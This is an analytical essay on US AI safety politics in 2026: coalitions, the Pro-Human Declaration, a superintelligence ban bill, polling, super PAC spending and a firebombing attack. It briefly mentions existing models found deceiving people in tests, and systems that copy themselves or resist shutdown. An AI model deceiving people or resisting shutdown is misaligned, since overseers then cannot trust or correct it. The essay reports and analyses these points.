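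The meeting's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists attendees from both ends of American politics and from both AI safety and AI ethics. They included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Joe Allen of Bannon's show. The ACLU, the conservative Heritage Foundation, EPIC and the AFL-CIO's technology arm also sent people. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress wrote in a biography for the meeting that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety hurt both sides. The hosts' own staff included a labor organizer and a moral theologian who works with churches.

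On March 4 the coalition published the result. The final text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control, concentrated power, family and childhood, personal liberty and corporate accountability. AFP's report, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), gives the number as 34, probably because a draft on the meeting's page lists one principle twice.

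The third principle says that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and controllability, and "strong public buy-in". Others in the same group call for an off-switch and rule out systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. AI safety groups therefore kept their most ambitious demand in a document they shared with unions and churches, which should ease the fear of an omnicause a little. But the Future of Life Institute had organized the workshops, chosen the guests and supplied the preamble. AI safety groups that join somebody else's coalition may have less say over the text.

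Endorsing a principle also commits a group to less than backing a law does. The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the list. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute added its own statement, in which it said that work must be central to any debate about AI and asked for bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research. The statement stresses the technology's limits and does not mention superintelligence. A union can honestly sign the declaration on these terms without promising to lobby for a pause.

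In a survey of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe, nearly as many as the 73 percent who wanted to protect children from manipulative AI. The most popular principle, with 83 percent agreement, was that humanity must remain in control of AI (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*).

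The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. This can be consistent with the declaration's polling, because people can support a ban without often thinking about the danger, and few would tell a pollster that humanity should lose control. Seismic's ranking better predicts what voters will raise with a candidate unprompted, but the declaration's polling suggests that they wouldn't mind a candidate raising superintelligence.

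By late 2026, 313 organizations and more than 900 individuals had signed the declaration. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". They agreed on the goal, but the declaration does not mention China, which poses the hardest question about how to reach it.

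### Jacob Coxon and the Pro-Human Assembly

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and gave a warning that spread widely. Within days, several leaders of AI companies publicly endorsed slower development. Security breaches by AI systems had already alarmed the public, so it's hard to separate Coxon's influence from that of the breaches. The coalition was ready to use these events, though none of its members had caused them.

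Several hundred people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15. Coxon was on the program with Senator Blackburn, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco (Curi 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). Speakers also included labor leaders and a bereaved parent, so someone who had joined because of jobs or children could hear a former insider describe the risk of losing control of AI. This is an example of frame bridging, although no survey shows how many attendees changed their minds.

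Sanders and Bannon also disagreed over timing and method on China. Sanders wanted Trump to seek the treaty, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit the following week. Bannon wanted the technology cutoff first and rules for American companies afterwards. He also thought Congress was too slow and said the answer "is going to have to be executive action", as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

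The two plans may be partly compatible. The United States could keep its best chips from China while negotiating a treaty, and could even use them as a bargaining tool. But a complete quarantine would hinder the inspections that a treaty needs. Bannon's sequence is a problem for AI safety even if a cutoff slows China down, because American companies would face no new limits in the meantime and might build a dangerous system first.

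The disagreement only partly follows party lines. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called two weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. Both proposals needed the president's help. A week after the assembly, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win everything. The coalition had put two of his best-known critics and allies on one stage but had not persuaded him of either plan.

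### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and published it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of AI had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the "corporate death penalty".

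The bill is good evidence against the fear that the populist left would forget about existential risk. In the spring, Sanders's AI legislation was a proposed ban on building data centers. Six months later he had a bill that dealt directly with superintelligence and didn't rely on concerns about electricity costs. At the assembly he still talked about losing tens of millions of jobs, but the bill's summary has no section on jobs or children. The bill gives McCoy a very strong example of a political ally taking up AI safety's own demand.

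AI safety advocates don't all support a permanent ban on superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Sanders and Casar's bill. One of them, DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, expected the current course of AI development to end in an "existential catastrophe". Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Unlike the bill, the Pro-Human Declaration would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed to it, so its hundreds of signatories can't be counted as supporters of a permanent ban.

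The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one and may cause further disputes. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many current systems already match people at a good number of tasks, so a strict regulator might conclude that some of them are illegal. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, and researchers have repeatedly found existing models deceiving people in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but the definitions would have to be tighter to guarantee that.

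Few people expected Sanders and Casar's bill to pass the Republican Congress. It will expire with this Congress, so they will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects improve somewhat in January, when Casar's party takes over the committees that decide which bills get a hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, another prominent progressive, backed a pause the day after the assembly. But the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including some Republicans, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

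A hearing is a much more realistic goal for 2027 than a law. The bill might also make a smaller measure look moderate, as SB 1047 perhaps did for SB 53. In that case the allies' most useful contribution would be to insist on keeping real tests and audits when Congress negotiates the smaller measure. Their record so far is mixed:

| Episode | Allies and their main reasons | AI safety measure at stake | Outcome by early December 2026 |
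|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Actors, women's groups and an economic-justice group, mostly supporting the safety case itself | Safety plans, audits, limits on releasing risky models | Passed, then vetoed despite the allies |
| SB 53, 2025 | The same economic-justice group; Anthropic, which already had a safety policy | Public safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law, without audits; broad alliances probably mattered little |
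| RAISE Act, 2025 | Parents worried about chatbots and social media | Safety plans, incident reports, limits on releasing risky models | Law, but without the limits on release that the parents had supported |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Child-safety advocates, governors, musicians, unions, populists | States' freedom to pass safety laws | Defeated; the allies were probably decisive |
| Later preemption attempts, 2025–2026 | Privacy groups, unions, consumer advocates defending state laws | SB 53, the RAISE Act and possible federal audits | State safety laws still in force; no federal law |
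| Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly, 2026 | Unions, churches, parents, conservatives, progressives | Conditional ban on superintelligence | Wide endorsement of the principle; no agreement on China |
| Superintelligence ban bill, 2026 | Progressives worried about jobs, corporate power and loss of control | Permanent ban, pause and federal approval | Not passed; needs a new introduction in January |

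## Party politics, funding and public trust: do alliances cost AI safety support?

Whether a bill passes or fails is weak evidence of how much public support a group loses by joining an alliance. A safety group that shares a stage with Bernie Sanders may put off Republicans who would otherwise back a testing law. A group that accepts a billionaire's money may lose supporters who thought it was independent. By the end of 2026, polls and a national election had provided enough evidence to check both concerns.

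### What people worry about

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a Seismic Foundation paper, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. This is slightly different from the claim, which comes from the foundation's 2025 research, that existential risk ranks last among the public's worries. A father can believe that AI might kill everyone and still respond more to a message about his daughter's chatbot. The paper also cites polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

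Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but a low score in a message test doesn't show which one caused it.

How high existential risk ranks also depends on which other worries are listed. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology research, ranked 16 worries about AI using data from October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and the fear that AI systems themselves might suffer came last by a clear margin. The Pew Research Center let people name the main risks in their own words. Its researcher Eileen Yam told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most common answer was the erosion of human abilities and relationships, followed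 by a broad group of worries about control.

AI was becoming a more prominent issue even before the alarming news of September 2026. Seismic's survey of five countries in June 2025 had found that people considered it less important than war, climate change or unemployment. A year later, just over a third of 18,000 people in 15 countries put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggests that AI gained more importance with the American public in one week than in the whole previous year, as Johnston (2026) noted in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

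At the end of that month, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. A testing law could address both concerns, since testers can check whether a model would help a terrorist and whether it resists control.

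Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted in late September. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. At least about 60 percent must hold both views, because only about 20 percent are missing from each group. Safety advocates and unions therefore already have overlapping audiences, which should help frame bridging between them.

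### A gap opens between the parties

In 2025, AI was still an unusually nonpartisan subject. Yam called it "a bit above the fray" that September. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults the following month and found that AI was not a polarized issue. Clearer Thinking found that political leaning had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

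A year later the polls showed a clear gap. The first two rows of the table, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, compare liberals with conservatives. The other rows compare Democrats with Republicans. The third is from the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the fourth is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

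| Percentage who | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| Were concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| Thought AI was developing too fast, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Called AI's risks very serious, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |

Only the first two rows track an opinion over time, and they don't show a conservative backlash. Conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, while liberals had become much more worried. So far AI safety has gained liberal supporters without losing many conservative ones. The danger is that conservatives will come to see it as a liberal cause and stop supporting it.

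These polls can't show whether AI safety's alliances caused the gap. Sanders had taken up the cause, but Donald Trump had also sided with the industry and called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Some Republicans may have followed Trump regardless of who the safety advocates' allies were.

Democratic and Republican voters still share many priorities on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each gave high priority to human control, workers and innovation. The environment mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with China mattered more to Republicans. Neither party has much of an advantage in public trust on AI. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

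Congress is divided along similar lines. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The agreement on safety may be shallow, because few members have had to cast a safety vote that would anger a donor.

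How much political support a safety group loses by taking on an ally therefore seems to depend on the ally's grievance. Protecting workers is about as popular with Republican voters as with Democratic ones, so a joint campaign with a union on that subject should lose the group little support. Opposing data centers is riskier in Washington, where it is the only AI subject on which a member of Congress's party predicts their position. The issue is much less partisan among people who live near the sites, as the November referenda showed. Bart Snyder, an Indiana farmer fighting a data center planned 300 yards from home, described the family to Mickle as "hard-core Republicans" but offered to join forces with opponents of any party. A safety group could work with the Snyders at a county meeting without endorsing a national construction ban.

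### Does a partisan ally spoil a popular cause?

People who want AI safety to stay nonpartisan often cite what happened to climate policy. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, argues that popular issues are different, because a politician who takes up a cause voters already like improves their own image without hurting the cause. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the immigration operation in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock's license-plate cameras, many right-wing users shared the news with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based", meaning admirable.

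These examples don't fully support Lovely's argument. The conservatives who praised Sanders may have already disliked the cameras. Trump's retreats show that criticism can change a president's decisions, but not how it affected Republican voters' opinions. The tariff case may even count against the argument when applied to AI. Tariffs had frightened investors, so dropping them helped the stock market, whereas Lovely expects Trump to see a freeze on AI development as bad for the market.

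The Green New Deal, a plan to combine climate policy with jobs and social programs, is a harder case for Lovely. In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019), Gustafson and colleagues tracked support for the plan using two national surveys rather than an experiment. In December 2018, 64 percent of Republican voters supported it when interviewers described it without mentioning that Democrats were behind it. By the following April, after Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other Democrats had made it famous, fewer than half did. Republicans who often watched Fox News were more likely to have heard of the plan and to oppose it.

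Lovely could answer that the Green New Deal's early support doesn't count as popularity, because most people had heard nothing about the plan in December 2018 and were reacting to a pleasant description. Lovely's claim covers only issues as prominent and popular as AI regulation had become by late 2026. By then people had heard a great deal about AI, including Trump's view of it, and 54 percent of Republicans still thought it was developing too fast. Opinions that have survived some criticism are probably harder to change. But few people had heard of any particular AI bill, so support for one could fall as quickly as support for the Green New Deal did.

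The surveys also don't show whether Republicans disliked the social programs in the plan or the people promoting it. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested the first possibility in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020). They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers show people packages of policies and vary the parts independently and at random, so they can work out how much each part raises or lowers support for the package. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee to a climate package raised support for it among Americans overall.

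This favors Alex McCoy's side of the argument, since it suggests that attaching popular economic measures to a less familiar cause can help. The two studies are also compatible, because bundling may win people over when they judge the contents for themselves, then lose some of them once party leaders tell them who sponsors the bundle. In the second case, who the sponsors are matters more than how many causes the bundle includes.

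An average support score also can't show whether a popular package is vulnerable to a side deal, as it would be if most of its appeal came from the minimum wage.

Researchers could test Lovely's claim about AI by describing the same AI testing law to four groups, telling one that Sanders supports it, another that Bannon does, a third that both do, and the fourth nothing about its supporters. If Lovely is right, Republicans who hear only about Sanders should like the law about as much as those who hear about nobody. A second round could add criticism from Trump, since any law Sanders backed would soon attract it.

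Lovely's practical advice is less controversial than the theory behind it. Lovely wants funders to support both right-wing and left-wing groups concerned about AI, and points out that corporations routinely give to both parties. If polarization is a serious danger, a right-wing group would be useful because conservatives might trust it. Even if it isn't, the group would be useful because it would bring its own audience.

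### Who pays for the movement

Humans First, which employs McCoy to organize the left, is an example of this approach. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Mickle describes Humans First as a conservative group spun off from the Center for AI Safety, which has had ties to effective altruism. Kremer said she got involved because of the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation.

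Opponents could accuse Humans First of astroturfing, calling it a populist front for experts who worry about extinction, but the charge would be fair only if the group told supporters that it had started on its own. Plenty of movements began with a grant or a parent organization, and Kremer had a political following long before joining this one. A short history on the group's website would be enough to show that it is open about its origins.

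The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded some of the organizations that people find when they first look for help with AI, Mickle reported. PauseAI's American branch has some money from effective altruists. Jack Gardner, a rock bassist, and Cathryn Gardner, who teaches band at an elementary school, started its local group in Boise, Idaho. Jack had discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. Outside money may help the Gardners reach more people, but it did not create their grievance. When Mickle wrote about them, they had recruited ten volunteers and collected 500 signatures.

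The industry's allies make the astroturfing charge forcefully. Johnston, writing in the online publication Model Republic, describes Twitter accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist aims, or for the benefit of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identify dozens of accounts that promoted such attacks, and sort the posts into nine arguments, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". Posts making each of the nine arguments spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

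Johnston concluded that much of this came from an overlapping network with links to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. It included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-backed political network that the firm helps fund. Other critics had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who considered safety fears hype.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns to hold them to their safety promises, and so is not a neutral observer. The evidence comes from a search for attacks, so it can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Coxon's announcement also had 173 million views, so critics might well have reacted at the same time without coordinating. The evidence does show that people with a financial stake helped spread the accusation that their opponents were motivated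 by money. Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups are working to publicize AI risk and deserve skepticism.

AI companies may be the allies that most damage public trust in AI safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a political network that favors stronger safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections, but a donation that covers a group's other costs can free up money for them. Company funding can also raise the suspicion that the movement exists to help one company beat its rivals, which a union's support does not.

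### What the super PACs bought

Public First and Leading the Future both operate through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

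The most expensive fight was over the Democratic congressional primary campaign of Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future, an industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Sledge's total for the race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost the nomination to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

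After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, whose ads used the nickname "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

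Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Newsweek also counted the industry among the losers, noting that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans had been AI boosters. But that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If, hypothetically, 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include about 13. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores.

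There are other reasons to doubt that AI decided the elections. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so this was a bad year for Republicans generally. In the closest races, most Republicans lost whether their money came from Leading the Future or Public First. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, those funded by Public First should have done better. Trump's popularity, the cost of living and corruption were also major campaign issues.

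Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, so campaign strategists clearly thought the issue would move votes. The complaint was often about money. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires for a data center, and went on to win.

A fairer test would check whether Republicans who were more supportive of AI did worse than other Republicans in similar districts. It would also have to separate data centers from AI safety, because voters can be furious about data centers without having a view on audits of advanced models.

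### When someone turns to violence

A movement that recruits widely also has less control over who acts in its name. Social scientists disagree about whether a movement's most extreme part, called its *radical flank*, helps or harms the moderates. Extremists may discredit everyone who shares their cause, or make moderates look reasonable by comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found evidence for the second effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change, participants learned about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied the other group's tactics and goals. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderate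 group was the same in every version, so the added support came only from the contrast with the other group.

Radical goals alone did not have this effect, which suggests that Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence may not make a testing law look moderate. However, people may judge competing bills differently from competing groups.

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the same house,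 but they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety were generally quick to do the same, but many outsiders were not. Users of Reddit and Instagram joked about the attack, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund.

The experiments are a poor guide to this case. Participants read about two separate groups, whereas the public heard about a suspect who had spent time in a moderate group's forum. Leicht's warning that outsiders can't tell AI safety's factions apart applies here, and promptly condemning the attack is one of the few ways a group can show the difference. The experiments also measured opinion right after participants read a description, not after a trial or a second attack. Even a reliable gain in support would not justify trying to burn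 down someone's home.

There is no sign that the attack had a large, lasting effect on Americans' opinions of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 30, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 percent did. But the attack could have changed how people see safety advocates without changing their opinions of AI, and too much else happened in those six months for a small effect to be detectable.

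Transformer argues that a broad movement might make such attacks less likely, because organizing gives angry people something useful to do. It notes that decades of climate activism, including warnings about humanity's survival, did not lead to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. This evidence is less reassuring about recruitment than about the warnings, because the people who cheered the attack came mostly from outside AI safety, and some of them are the angry newcomers a broad coalition hopes to attract. Organizers who recruit them will need rules against violence and will have to enforce those rules even against popular members, as the Center for AI Safety did when it parted with John Sherman over his remark about burning down the labs.
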